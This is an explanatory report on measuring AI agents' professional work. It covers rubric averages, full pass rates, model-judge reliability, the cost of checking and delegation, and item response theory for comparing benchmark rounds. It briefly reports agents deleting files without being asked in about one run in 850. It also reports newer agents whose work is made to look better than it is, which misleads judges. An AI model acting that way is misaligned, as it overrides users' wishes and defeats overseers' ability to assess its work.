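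Gates can also be too harsh. In a music task, the same model had to turn a recording into a printed score, a MIDI file (which stores the notes for playback) and a screenshot. It exported the MIDI file, but not a confirmed score or screenshot. It therefore got zero, and the program never checked whether the notes were right. A real client might have listened to the file and asked for the rest.

About 93% of the task designs use only ordinary code for scoring. The others involve things like animations and rendered scenes, for which Sun and colleagues use a model judge. They ask it narrow questions rather than whether the work is good. For example, one question is whether an orange circle, which identifies the software the agent used, is visible in the corner of a window. Code then combines the answers into a score.

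### Results on *Agents' Last Exam*

Sun and colleagues divide the public tasks into three overlapping groups. The easiest has 67 tasks that current agents can partly do, another has one task for each of the 55 subfields, and the hardest has 38 tasks. These are the launch results for three of the stronger set-ups, with the full pass rate followed by the mean score.

| Set-up | Easiest | One per subfield | Hardest |
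|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 38.1% / 64.7 | 22.7% / 36.0 | 0% / 11.2 |
| GPT-5.5 in ALE-Claw | 32.8% / 67.4 | 23.6% / 41.1 | 2.6% / 12.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 34.3% / 63.4 | 20.9% / 34.1 | 0% / 5.2 |

On the easiest tasks, GPT-5.5 in Codex earned almost two thirds of the available credit but finished little more than a third of the tasks. The ranking of the set-ups also depends on the measure. ALE-Claw, a simple scaffold that Sun and colleagues built themselves, had a higher mean score than Codex in every group, but Codex had the higher full pass rate overall, at 24.0% against 23.0%. These differences are small, but a developer could advertise either product by picking the measure that favoured it.

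The average full pass rate on the 38 hardest tasks was below 1%. No set-up fully passed more than one of them, and a single pass adds 2.6 percentage points to a set-up's rate. The average is a poor measure of how agents perform on professional work in general, because Sun and colleagues reserved this group for the tasks on which most agents score zero.

Scores have risen since then. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard run by one of the benchmark's funders, Gemini 4 Carbon is first with a full pass rate of 45.9% and a mean score of 77.4%. Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 follow with full pass rates of 43.4% each, and GPT-6 Astra has 42.6%. The leaderboard uses 122 tasks, so Gemini 4 Carbon fully passed only four more than GPT-6 Astra.

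These are overall figures, so they can't be compared fairly with the 1% for the hardest group. Even the 24.0% from launch isn't directly comparable, because the tasks have changed. GPT-6 Astra had a full pass rate of 34.2% on the 147 tasks of Snorkel AI's earlier leaderboard, over eight points lower than on the new version.

### One set of work, three scores

The following example uses invented results for ten legal memos written by the same agent. A rubric lists ten criteria for each memo, and a lawyer compares each memo with one written by a professional.

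| Memo | Criteria met | All met? | Compared with the professional's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Yes | Better |
| 2 | 10 | Yes | Worse |
| 3 | 9 | No | Better |
| 4 | 9 | No | Better |
| 5 | 9 | No | Better |
| 6 | 9 | No | Tie |
| 7 | 9 | No | Worse |
| 8 | 9 | No | Worse |
| 9 | 8 | No | Tie |
| 10 | 8 | No | Worse |

The agent met 90 of the 100 criteria, so its rubric average is 90%. Only two of the ten memos met every criterion, so its full pass rate is 20%. Four memos were better than the professional's, two were as good and four were worse, so its win-or-tie rate is 60%, which in this case means parity with the professional. The agent could accurately be described as nearly perfect, usually inadequate or as good as a lawyer, depending on which score is reported.

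Memo 2 met every criterion but lost to the professional's memo, perhaps because it was so badly organised that the client would struggle to use it. The rubric had no criterion for organisation. Memo 3 won despite missing a criterion, because the professional's memo had worse faults. To score a full pass, an agent must therefore meet a standard that the professional may not meet.

The average also doesn't show how errors are spread across memos. A second agent that met all ten criteria on nine memos and none on the tenth would have the same 90% average, but a full pass rate of 90%. A law firm would probably prefer the second agent, since its one failure would be obvious and the other nine memos would need no corrections.

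Rubric averages also depend on how finely the designer divides the criteria. Suppose one criterion requires a memo to state both the right deadline and the right amount. If the designer splits it in two, a memo with only the right deadline earns half the credit instead of none. The full pass rate doesn't change, because the memo still has to get both right. But it falls if the designer adds trivial criteria, because a memo with the wrong font then fails just like one with the wrong law.

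The choice of measure depends partly on how the work will be used. If a lawyer will revise every memo, partial credit is informative, because a memo that meets nine criteria may need only a small correction. If the memos go straight to clients, the full pass rate is more relevant. The win-or-tie rate is the most useful of the three for someone choosing between the agent and a person, provided the person in the comparison is similar to the one they would hire.

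An agent's work can win a comparison without being good enough. In *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026), an expert compared websites that different agents had built from the same designs, and also rated each one out of 5. Only 60% of the winning websites got at least a 4, the lowest passing mark. A 4 meant the website still needed a round of engineering work, and only a 5 meant it was ready to use.

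### Rare but serious errors

In the example, suppose that memo 8 failed one criterion because it gave the wrong deadline for an appeal, while memo 3 failed one because it left out a heading. Both score 90%, but the error in memo 8 could lose the client's case. The full pass rate doesn't distinguish them either, because both fail. The lawyer who compared the memos would probably notice the wrong deadline, but can record only that memo 8 was worse.

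A designer can deal with this by giving the deadline more weight or by making it a gate. With a gate, memo 8 would score zero and the agent's average would fall from 90% to 81%. Either change works for errors the designer foresees, but it is harder to write a criterion for an error nobody has thought of, such as insulting the client.

Patwardhan and colleagues looked for such errors directly. They took work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's and asked other experts how bad it was. The most common answer was that it was acceptable but not as good. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and roughly 3% were "catastrophic", a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. In another 23% of cases, the second expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's.

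GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so the 3% of losses that were catastrophic come to nearly 2% of all its work. That rate would be high for a nurse or an accountant who handles hundreds of cases a year. But the experts didn't rate the professionals' losing work in the same way, so it is unclear how much worse GPT-5 was than a person. GPT-5 is also an old model, and the rate for current models may be very different. Patwardhan and colleagues also leave the cost of catastrophic mistakes out of their estimates of how much time and money models could save.

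Most benchmarks are too small to show that serious errors are rare. If an agent makes a serious error with probability *p* on each task, the chance of seeing none in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. An agent with no serious errors in 50 tasks could still make one on up to about 6% of tasks, or up to about 1.4% if it had none in 220. To be similarly confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 tasks without a serious error.

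In APEX-Agents, agents deleted files without being asked to in about one run in 850. A benchmark of 50 tasks, each run once, would have a 94% chance of missing an error that rare. A high score on a small professional benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe to run unsupervised, whichever scoring method is used.

### Do model judges agree with experts?

Expert graders are expensive, so most benchmarks use model judges for work that a program can't check. OpenAI's GPT-5-based judge for GDPval agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time. Experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, so the judge looks almost as good as a person.

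The comparison is less flattering once chance is taken into account. A standard way to do this is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If chance agreement were 50%, kappa would be roughly 0.42 between two experts and 0.31 between the judge and an expert, or about three quarters as high. If chance agreement were 60%, the judge's kappa with an expert would be only about half that between two experts.

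The judge was also less reliable on work by OpenAI's own strongest models, which fits earlier evidence that models tend to favour their own answers. It couldn't properly grade 12 of the 220 public tasks, in some cases because it had no internet access or struggled with sounds other than speech. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for experts.

Gupta and Chandwani tested whether better rubrics make judges more reliable. Three models from different companies judged how agents went about building the websites. On the same 92 runs, the average kappa between judges was 0.46 with eight rubrics written by a language model and 0.60 with four written by experienced engineers. The engineers' rubrics referred to things a judge could see in the record, such as whether the agent had set up the colours and fonts before building the page. The number of rubrics also changed, so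 it isn't certain how much of the improvement came from the engineers' expertise.

Model judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. When Gupta and Chandwani compared the models' marks with a human expert's on individual runs, agreement was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.08 for the finished websites and 0.06 for the process. They used only one expert, so some of the disagreement may reflect that person's taste.

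The overall rankings were more similar. Both the expert and the judges placed Claude Code and Codex above Gemini CLI, although only the judges distinguished between the top two. In a second set of tasks, agents produced teaching videos and presentations from source documents. Human experts preferred Codex's and Gemini's work equally often, in 34.2% of each agent's comparisons. With the model judge, Gemini won 47.8% of its comparisons and Codex won 33.1%, probably because the judge put too much weight on polish and too little on accuracy.

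A judge can be poor at marking single pieces of work and still rank agents correctly if its mistakes are random. Suppose it wrongly fails 20% of good work and wrongly passes 20% of bad work. An agent whose work is good 60% of the time would score 56%, and one whose work is good 40% of the time would score 44%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, but the order is still right, and testing the agents on more tasks makes the order clearer.

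Testing agents on more tasks doesn't correct for a biased judge. Suppose two agents both do good work 40% of the time, but one of them makes its bad work look attractive. If the judge passes 80% of good work, 30% of attractive bad work and 10% of plain bad work, the agent with the attractive work would score 50% and the other 38%, entirely because of presentation.

The Center for AI Safety's judge for the Remote Labor Index matched human graders on earlier models but greatly overrated newer ones. A judge that agrees with experts on current agents may therefore misjudge later ones, which can have new ways of making work look better than it is.

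Asking a model several times does not solve the problem, because the model can make the same mistake every time. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt each task in APEX-Agents ten times. When all ten attempts gave the same value, that value was wrong 34% of the time, according to the benchmark's rubrics. When the attempts disagreed, the most common value was right in 47% of cases, although at least one attempt was right in 74%.

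Letting the model investigate worked better. Zhang and colleagues gave it the source files and tools for checking claims, and told it to settle disagreements between attempts and look for errors they all shared. On average across five benchmarks, the attempts it selected scored more than four points higher than a single attempt, while majority voting brought only a modest gain. The model was choosing among its own answers rather than marking other agents' work, but the lesson probably applies there too. To find out whether a report's revenue figure came from the draft accounts or the final ones, a judge needs to be able to open both files.

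## How can a score be turned into money?

To turn a score into money, a buyer needs to know what the work is worth, what the agent costs to run, and what it costs to find and repair the agent's failures. An agent that scores 60% on a test of legal work therefore doesn't automatically save 60% of a lawyer's fee. The cost of failures is the hardest of the three to measure, and it often decides whether using the agent pays.

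### Hours times wage

The simplest way to price a task is to multiply the hours a professional would need by their hourly wage. Patwardhan and colleagues did this for GDPval, using the median US wage for each occupation and experts' estimates of the time. The mean value is $391, well above the median of $147, because a few tasks are very long. The most expensive task is worth $32,029, about 6% of the value of all 1,320 tasks. A score weighted by money would therefore depend heavily on a handful of tasks.

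Lu and colleagues refined the method for AlphaEval. A language model lists the roles each task requires and estimates the hours for each role, and experts then correct the estimates. For US workers, the researchers add 30% to the wage to cover benefits such as health insurance and paid leave. They use a range of wages, from the 25th to the 75th percentile. If that range were $30 to $50 an hour, a ten-hour task would be worth $390 to $650.

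Both versions assume a task is worth what an employer pays for the time spent on it. But the cost of the labour an agent might replace can differ greatly from what the client gains. A tax adviser who spends an hour finding a missed deadline may save the client many times the fee, while a report that nobody reads is worth nothing however long it took to write. Xu and colleagues similarly warn against treating working hours or annotators' pay as the actual economic return.

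The Remote Labor Index uses the prices freelancers charged instead of estimates. Mazeika and colleagues add up these prices for the projects an agent completed and call the total "dollars earned". In October 2025, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, because it succeeded mainly on low-priced ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 both completed 2.1%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned $1,280 and Grok 4 earned $858. They completed so few projects that a single $500 project could have reversed their order.

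### Technology-market fit

The price of the work is more useful when compared with the cost of having an agent do it. Chen and colleagues propose making this comparison on a graph for each profession, with cost on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical. They want to find technology-market fit, the point at which an agent delivers acceptable quality at a price the market will pay.

The region the market accepts is at the upper left, where performance is high and cost is low. The cost of human labour is part of its boundary, because clients have little reason to pay more for an agent than for a person who does equally good work. The region technology can reach is at the lower right, because it is easy to produce poor work at a high cost. Its boundary is the best performance that existing products achieve at each cost. An agent has technology-market fit where the two regions overlap.

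The following invented figures are for a shortlist of job candidates.

| Quality of the shortlist | Most a client would pay | Least an agent could do it for |
|---|---|---|
| 60 out of 100 | $20 | $5 |
| 80 out of 100 | $120 | $30 |
| 95 out of 100 | $300 | $900 |

There is fit at the two lower levels of quality but not at 95, so a client who needs an excellent shortlist would still hire a headhunter. The gain in money is the horizontal gap at the quality the client wants, which is $90 for a shortlist that scores 80. Chen and colleagues instead describe the area of the overlap as the value an agent adds per task, but this can't be literally right, because the area is measured in dollars multiplied by points of performance.

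Chen and colleagues expect every profession to go through three stages:

1. The regions don't overlap. Agents are tools or concepts that have little effect on people's work.
2. The regions begin to overlap. Agents take over repetitive work and work of moderate quality, while people keep the harder work. Firms may spend some of what they save on the scarce experts who can do it.
3. Experts no longer deliver most results themselves. They build the tests and training for specialised agents, and sell the agents' services at scale.

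They think that better models, more computing power and more data will move a profession into the second stage, but that reaching the third depends on experts choosing to take part.

Most of this is a proposal. Chen and colleagues measured the agents' scores and recorded how long human experts needed for each task. They say they "aim to report" the curves, but their paper gives no costs for the agents, and its graphs of the three stages are sketches. o3 scored 78.5 on recruitment, but without its cost, that result can't be plotted on the graph. The results therefore can't show whether recruitment had reached technology-market fit in 2025, or whether xbench can predict when a profession will.

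### A graph with real data

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has drawn a similar graph for one research task. The task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR interviewed two prolific contributors, whose answers implied that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. It then had agents try to improve on a record from March 2026 and tracked their progress as their spending rose.

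The agents' progress slowed as they spent more, so the better ones were better value than people on a small budget but worse value on a large one. METR calls the budget at which agents and people are equal value the expenditure horizon, and estimated it at between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had horizons in the thousands of dollars. The estimate of how human progress varies with spending is very rough, and stronger models have come out since.

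The speedrun suits this kind of graph because seconds of training time are an undisputed measure of performance. It is much harder to say what a 1% better marketing plan would be, or what a client would pay for it. That may be one reason xbench's curves are difficult to draw.

### Cost per task and cost per success

Testers increasingly report what an agent costs to run alongside its score. In November 2026, for example, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on the firm's general index at about 15% of the cost per task. For a company running thousands of tasks a day, that saving could matter more than a slightly higher score.

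But cost per task counts failures as well as successes. If each attempt costs $2 and half of them succeed, a success costs $4. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the cost of an attempt by the success rate. An agent that never succeeds has an infinite cost per success, so the paper also includes the price of a human expert, who is assumed to be right nearly every time.

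Agents can rank very differently by cost per success than by score. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write usable training tasks for other AI systems. A usable task costs between $4.81 and $27.69, depending on the agent. Two models had almost the same score, 0.184 and 0.177, but one cost 2.3 times as much as the other.

Dividing by the success rate works well when successes are easy to recognise, as with code that has tests. But somebody has to read a legal memo to find out whether it succeeded, and the calculation leaves out the cost of that review. The Remote Labor Index's measure of savings, autoflation, leaves it out too. Autoflation is the percentage fall in the total cost of a set of projects when each is done by the cheapest method that succeeds. Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700 when people do them, and an agent can do only the first, for $10. The total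 falls from $1,000 to $910, so autoflation is 9%. A real client would also have paid for the agent's two failed runs and for someone to find out that they had failed.

### The expected cost of delegating a task

A simple formula includes the cost of checking. Suppose that a person checks everything the agent produces and redoes whatever is wrong:

expected cost = agent cost + checking cost + (1 − success rate) × human cost

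Delegating the task pays if this comes to less than the human cost, which is the case when

success rate > (agent cost + checking cost) / human cost

Take a task that costs $120 when a person does it, with an agent that costs $5 a run. If checking costs $20, delegation pays when the success rate is above 25/120, or about 21%. If checking costs $90, it pays only above 95/120, or about 79%. The expected costs at three success rates are:

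| Success rate | Checking costs $20 | Checking costs $90 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $109 | $179 |
| 60% | $73 | $143 |
| 90% | $37 | $107 |

An agent that is right 30% of the time can therefore be worth using while one that is right 60% of the time is not. The agent's price hardly matters here, since making it free would lower the two thresholds only to 17% and 75%. For work like this, a firm would gain far more from making the output easier to check than from finding a cheaper model.

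A firm can also save money by checking only the work most likely to be wrong, if it can reliably identify that work. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 750 medical audits. In each audit, an agent reads a patient's record, answers a question such as whether a scan was followed by kidney injury, and states how confident it is. A rule determines which answers go to a clinician.

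GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would show them as equals. But to meet the same 76% reliability target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%. Over 1,000 audits, GPT-5.4 would need 96 more reviews.

### When checking misses failures

The formula assumes that the checker catches every failure. If not, some bad work goes to the client, and its cost has to be included:

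expected cost = agent cost + checking cost + (1 − success rate) × [share caught × human cost + (1 − share caught) × cost of a missed failure]

In the example with $20 of checking, suppose the agent succeeds 60% of the time and the checker catches 80% of failures. Of every 100 tasks, 32 have to be redone and eight failures are missed. If missed failures cost nothing, the expected cost per task would be about $63, less than the $73 with perfect checking. A careless checker can therefore appear to save money, because less work gets redone. Once a missed failure costs more than about $710, delegation no longer saves money. At $1,000, the expected cost is $143 per task, and the agent would need a success rate of about 68% to be worth using, compared with 21% under perfect checking.

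A fair comparison also has to include people's mistakes. If the person doing the $120 task makes an unnoticed mistake 5% of the time, and each mistake costs $1,000, the true human cost is $170. Delegation then costs about $159, including mistakes at the same rate in the work the person redoes, so it is again cheaper.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses how much checking workers would choose to do. In its main example, the agent succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%, so delegating without checking lowers the success rate by ten percentage points. If the worker catches half of the agent's errors and redoes those tasks, the success rate rises to 78%, which is better than the worker alone.

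But the worker does the checking, while the employer bears much of the cost of a failure. In the model, it can therefore be rational for a worker to check too little, and a small difference in skill at spotting errors can determine whether someone checks carefully or not at all. The model is theoretical, but it partly fits an account from Stanford Graduate School of Business of how accountants use AI. Senior accountants tended to step in when the system's confidence dropped, whereas junior staff were more likely to accept its output even when it was flagged as uncertain.

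### GDPval's estimates of time and money saved

Patwardhan and colleagues applied the simpler formula to GDPval's 220 public tasks. On average, a task took an expert 404 minutes and cost $361, while reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes and cost $86. They defined a model's success rate as the share of comparisons it won against a professional. The table gives their estimates of how many times cheaper each model is than an unaided expert. A figure below 1 means using the model costs more.

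| Model | Success rate | No checking or repair | Try once, then redo failures | Keep trying until it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

The ratio of 474 implies that a GPT-5 run costs about $0.76. With checking and repair, trying GPT-5 once costs $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or about $307, which saves $54 a task. GPT-5 is 90 times as fast as an expert before checking, but only 1.12 times as fast with checking and repair. GPT-4o is the cheapest model in the table to run, but it is the only one that would lose money if used, because its success rate is below the break-even point of about 24%.

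The last column assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success, which is doubtful. Suppose instead that GPT-5 could always do 39% of the tasks and never the rest. Allowing it a second attempt would then raise the average cost from $307 to $360, almost exactly what the expert costs alone. The real figure is probably between these two cases. Patwardhan and colleagues also point out an opposite bias, which overstates the cost, because people learn to write better instructions after a failure and get faster at reviewing.

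The definition of failure matters even more. These estimates assume that the expert redoes the task from scratch whenever the model's work is judged worse than the professional's. But other experts considered only about 29% of GPT-5's losing work bad or catastrophic. If a client accepted the rest, GPT-5's failure rate would fall from 61% to about 18%. Trying GPT-5 once would then cost about $151, making it 2.4 times cheaper than an expert instead of 1.18 times.

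The $86 review cost is also uncertain because it is based on the time graders took to compare pieces of work, one of them by a professional. A real reviewer may have only one piece to read, which saves time, but has no professional's version to compare it with.

The estimates also leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which made up nearly 2% of GPT-5's work. If reviewers missed half of them, an average loss of about $5,400 per missed mistake would cancel the $54 saving.

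Companies and researchers often report cost figures that leave out the cost of checking the model's work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* reports that the model did GDPval tasks at more than 11 times the speed and less than 1% of the cost of experts, with a win-or-tie rate of 70.9%. With $86 of checking and the same rule for repairs, the cost would be about $195 a task, or 54% of the expert's. OpenAI presents the figures as a sign of what the model can do with human oversight, but that oversight would cost more than running the model. Even a model that never failed would cost about a quarter as much as an expert if people still checked all its work.

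Wang and colleagues compared human and agent workers and reported an average cost per task of $24.79 for people, $0.94 for an agent using GPT-4o and $2.39 for one using Claude Sonnet 4. They add that people may still need to verify the agents' work. If checking cost the same share of the human price as in GDPval, it would add about $6 per task, more than either agent costs.

### Twelve accountants against Claude

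Barton's October 2026 study for Mercor compared the cost of Claude Opus 5 and 12 junior accountants as well as their performance. Claude scored 100% on all 20 attempts, while the accountants averaged about 37% and took far longer. The accountants were all licensed and had about five and a half years of experience on average. They worked without AI on four simplified tasks from Mercor's accounting benchmark. In each, they had to find the right numbers in a company's files at the end of the month, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

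The accountants' scores ranged from 0% to about 90%. Each criterion met cost $0.21 for Claude and $10.35 for the accountants at the median US wage, a 49-fold difference. Barton had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but the model's perfect scores left no room for improvement.

Part of that 49-fold difference comes from the accountants' mistakes, because Barton divides their cost by the number of criteria they met. They cost roughly $3.80 per criterion attempted, or 18 times as much as Claude. Neither ratio includes the cost of checking the work. Clients also don't buy individual criteria, since accounts that are 37% right may be worth nothing.

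The average of 37% is imprecise because it comes from only 12 people. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error would be about nine points. This doesn't affect the ranking, because even the best accountant scored below Claude. The small number of tasks is a bigger problem. Claude's 20 attempts covered only four tasks, and even a perfect record on 20 different tasks would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%.

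The tasks also favoured the model. Mercor's task writers had originally designed them to stump AI, adding compounding traps so that one overlooked number could ruin a score. They expected a junior accountant to score only 30%. The work called for close attention to instructions and files, which Barton says is what models do best. The accountants had no colleagues to ask and no prior knowledge of the company, and the test did not include client communication. The perfect result does not extend to Mercor's unsimplified benchmark of 100 tasks, for which *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* gives a highest score of 71.5%.

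Mercor's commercial interest is a reason for some caution. A striking result brings attention to its benchmarks, and Mercor uses the article to invite readers who want to work on similar problems to get in touch. But Barton states most of these limitations openly and says Mercor considered not publishing because people might misread the findings. The headline, "AI Now Outperforms Junior Accountants", is still much broader than four tasks can support.

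The result is good evidence that agents can do some well-defined accounting work faster, better and more cheaply than many qualified people. It also makes the assumption of perfect checking less plausible, because an accountant who would score 37% on a task may not notice when an agent gets it wrong. A firm might therefore have to pay someone more senior to check the work.

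## Can scores be compared when the tests keep changing?

Suppose a firm tests an agent in June and finds that it fails too often to justify the cost of checking its work. In December the firm wants to know whether agents have improved enough to try again. It could reuse the June test, but newer agents may have been trained on the answers. A higher score on a different test may only mean that the tasks were easier.

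### Fixed tests leak and age

Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in later models' training data, and those models can then score well by remembering the answers. According to HSG, this is inevitable for any fixed, published test. Designers can reduce the risk by keeping tasks private, but they differ in how many they withhold. Brand and Burnham report that all 480 of the original APEX-Agents tasks are public, compared with 220 of GDPval's 1,320 and only 10 of the Remote Labor Index's 240. Some of the freelancers' finished work for the Remote Labor Index is also online, so the testers block the sites where it appears, although there may be copies elsewhere.

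A model's score can change sharply when a test's tasks are replaced. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt from software vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Leaked answers could explain part of the gap, but the newer vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit. Researchers could check by running both versions on an older model whose training ended before either set of vulnerabilities became public. If that model also does much worse on the new version, the new tasks are probably harder.

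A test can also become outdated without its tasks leaking. Roughly 11 of GDPval's public tasks involve dates that have now passed, such as the energy forecast for early 2025. A newer model may know what happened from its training data, so cutting off web access wouldn't fully solve the problem. Even if knowing the outcomes raised a model's win-or-tie rate on those 11 tasks by 20 percentage points, its overall rate would rise by only one point, though the effect grows as the test gets older. Brand and Burnham also expect more of the web pages that tasks rely on to disappear. They checked only whether the links worked, so some pages that still load may no longer contain the information an agent needs.

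### Live tests change between rounds

A live test avoids much of the leakage problem by replacing its tasks regularly. Chen and colleagues cite LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, two general benchmarks whose designers keep adding new questions, and plan to do the same for xbench.

When the tests change, scores from different rounds are no longer comparable, as HSG found with its own question sets. This matters to the firm because it likes to judge start-up founders by how fast they improve, and wanted to judge AI the same way.

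Agents' scores are harder to compare because the products change as well as the tests. Chen and colleagues ran their first tests through the products' own websites in May 2025, a month without major updates. By a later round, a company may have replaced or withdrawn the version they tested. In their imaginary table of three products tested every two months, many cells are empty because a version either hasn't come out yet or is no longer available.

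Testers can keep one part of the test constant by saving copies of web pages. Epoch AI describes a research benchmark, DeepResearchBench, that gives agents pages from an earlier snapshot instead of the live internet. This works well for questions about the past, but it would suit xbench's marketing tasks less well because a client wants influencers who are popular now.

### Item response theory

Chen and colleagues propose to compare rounds with item response theory, a statistical model from educational testing. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question (or "item") together, so that a student who sat a hard exam isn't treated as weaker than one who sat an easy exam. The probability of a correct answer is

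p(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the agent's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the item separates stronger agents from weaker ones. An agent whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success.

If an agent has an ability of 1 and the items in June have a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0, it should get 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, of them right. If the items in December have the same discrimination but a difficulty of 1, it should get 50% right. Its score would fall by 23 points although its ability is the same.

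The curve is steepest where ability equals difficulty, and its slope there is a/4. At that point, raising ability by 0.1 adds about 2.5 percentage points to the score if discrimination is 1, and about five if it is 2. Chen and colleagues wrongly describe items with higher discrimination as having a "gentler slope" that separates a wider range of agents, and HSG repeats the mistake, although both use the standard formula.

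Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two general benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. On Epoch's scale, WeirdML has a discrimination of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has 0.21, so a model needs to gain about 35 points of ability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar ability, as long as their ability is close to its difficulty. Models far above or below that all score near 100% or 0%.

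xbench would need a slightly different formula. The standard one predicts right and wrong answers, whereas xbench's judge gives marks from 1 to 5, and Chen and colleagues don't explain how they would convert them.

### What links one round to another

The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. If two rounds have no agents or items in common, adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty in the second round doesn't change how well the model fits the scores. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether the second round had better agents or easier items.

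Running the same agent on both the old and new tests solves this. In the example below, agent A is the one from the calculation above, and agent B is new in December.

| | June score | December score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A, unchanged | 73% | 50% |
| Agent B | Not tested | 62% |

B is more able than A, even though the top score fell from A's 73% in June to B's 62% in December. A's own score also fell, which shows that the December items are harder by 1. B's 62% puts its ability 0.5 above their difficulty, at 1.5, compared with 1 for A, so B would have scored about 82% in June. Without A's December result, B's 62% could equally have come from an ability of 0.5 and items no harder than June's.

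Shared tasks work in the same way. If both rounds include the same ten tasks, a statistician can use the results on them to place all the agents on one scale, then use the agents' abilities to estimate how hard the new tasks are. Without either kind of link, any comparison depends entirely on an assumption, such as that both rounds are equally hard.

With only one shared agent, a small test gives an imprecise estimate of how much the difficulty changed between rounds. With 50 tasks per round, as in each of xbench's professional benchmarks, the standard error of that estimate would be about 0.43, so the December tasks could plausibly be harder by anything from 0.2 to 1.8. Nine shared agents would reduce the standard error to about 0.14. If the rounds also differ in discrimination, linking them requires at least two shared agents with different abilities.

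The link also has to stay the same between rounds, which is difficult for the same reasons Chen and colleagues wanted an index. If a company quietly improves agent A between June and December, A's score will fall by less than it should, and the new items will look easier than they are. A shared task on the live web can change in difficulty when a website closes. If a shared task leaks, later agents will do better on it, which looks like a gain in ability. The safest links would probably be private tasks with stable answers, and a model whose weights the testers hold, running in an unchanging scaffold.

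### The trial on OpenCompass

Chen and colleagues tried the method on results from OpenCompass, a leaderboard of general tests for language models. Its operators have changed the questions every one to three months since February 2024, so the raw scores rank the models within each round but don't show progress between rounds. The estimated abilities rise over time. They show Google's Gemini models improving quickly after October 2024, and two jumps for the Chinese developer DeepSeek with its V2 and R1 models.

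These trends are plausible, but that is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, since everyone already knew that models had improved. A stronger test would be to hide some of the scores and check whether the estimates predict them. The trial also avoids the hardest part of xbench's problem, which is that nobody outside the company can retest an agent product that has gone offline, whereas anyone can retest an old language model if its weights are public. Because the trial's questions are general, it can't show whether one ability score is enough to describe performance in recruitment or marketing.

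### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

Epoch AI applies a similar method much more widely. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), places models and benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Most of the benchmarks test general skills such as maths, coding and reasoning, but the list also includes GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index.

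The formula is the same, except that each "item" is a whole benchmark and the result is a percentage score rather than a right or wrong answer. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare the benchmarks' difficulty. If the same models score 80% on one and 20% on another, the second must be harder. A model tested only on the harder benchmark can still be placed on the same scale. Epoch includes a model only if it has at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes are weak evidence of its ability.

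The units of Epoch's scale are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and measures everything else relative to those two models. By its formula, their expected scores are about 23% and 59% on WeirdML, but 4% and 72% on ARC-AGI. The same 20-point difference in ability can therefore look almost twice as large on one test as on another.

Before fitting its statistical model, Epoch adjusts scores for lucky guesses and known errors in the tests. In the first version of FrontierMath's main set of advanced mathematics problems, 43% of the problems had errors, so the highest score an AI model could fairly get was 57%. Epoch therefore converts a raw score of 40% on that version to about 70%. It also treats the corrected version as a separate benchmark with its own difficulty. The same approach would suit the revised versions of APEX-Agents and *Agents' Last Exam*.

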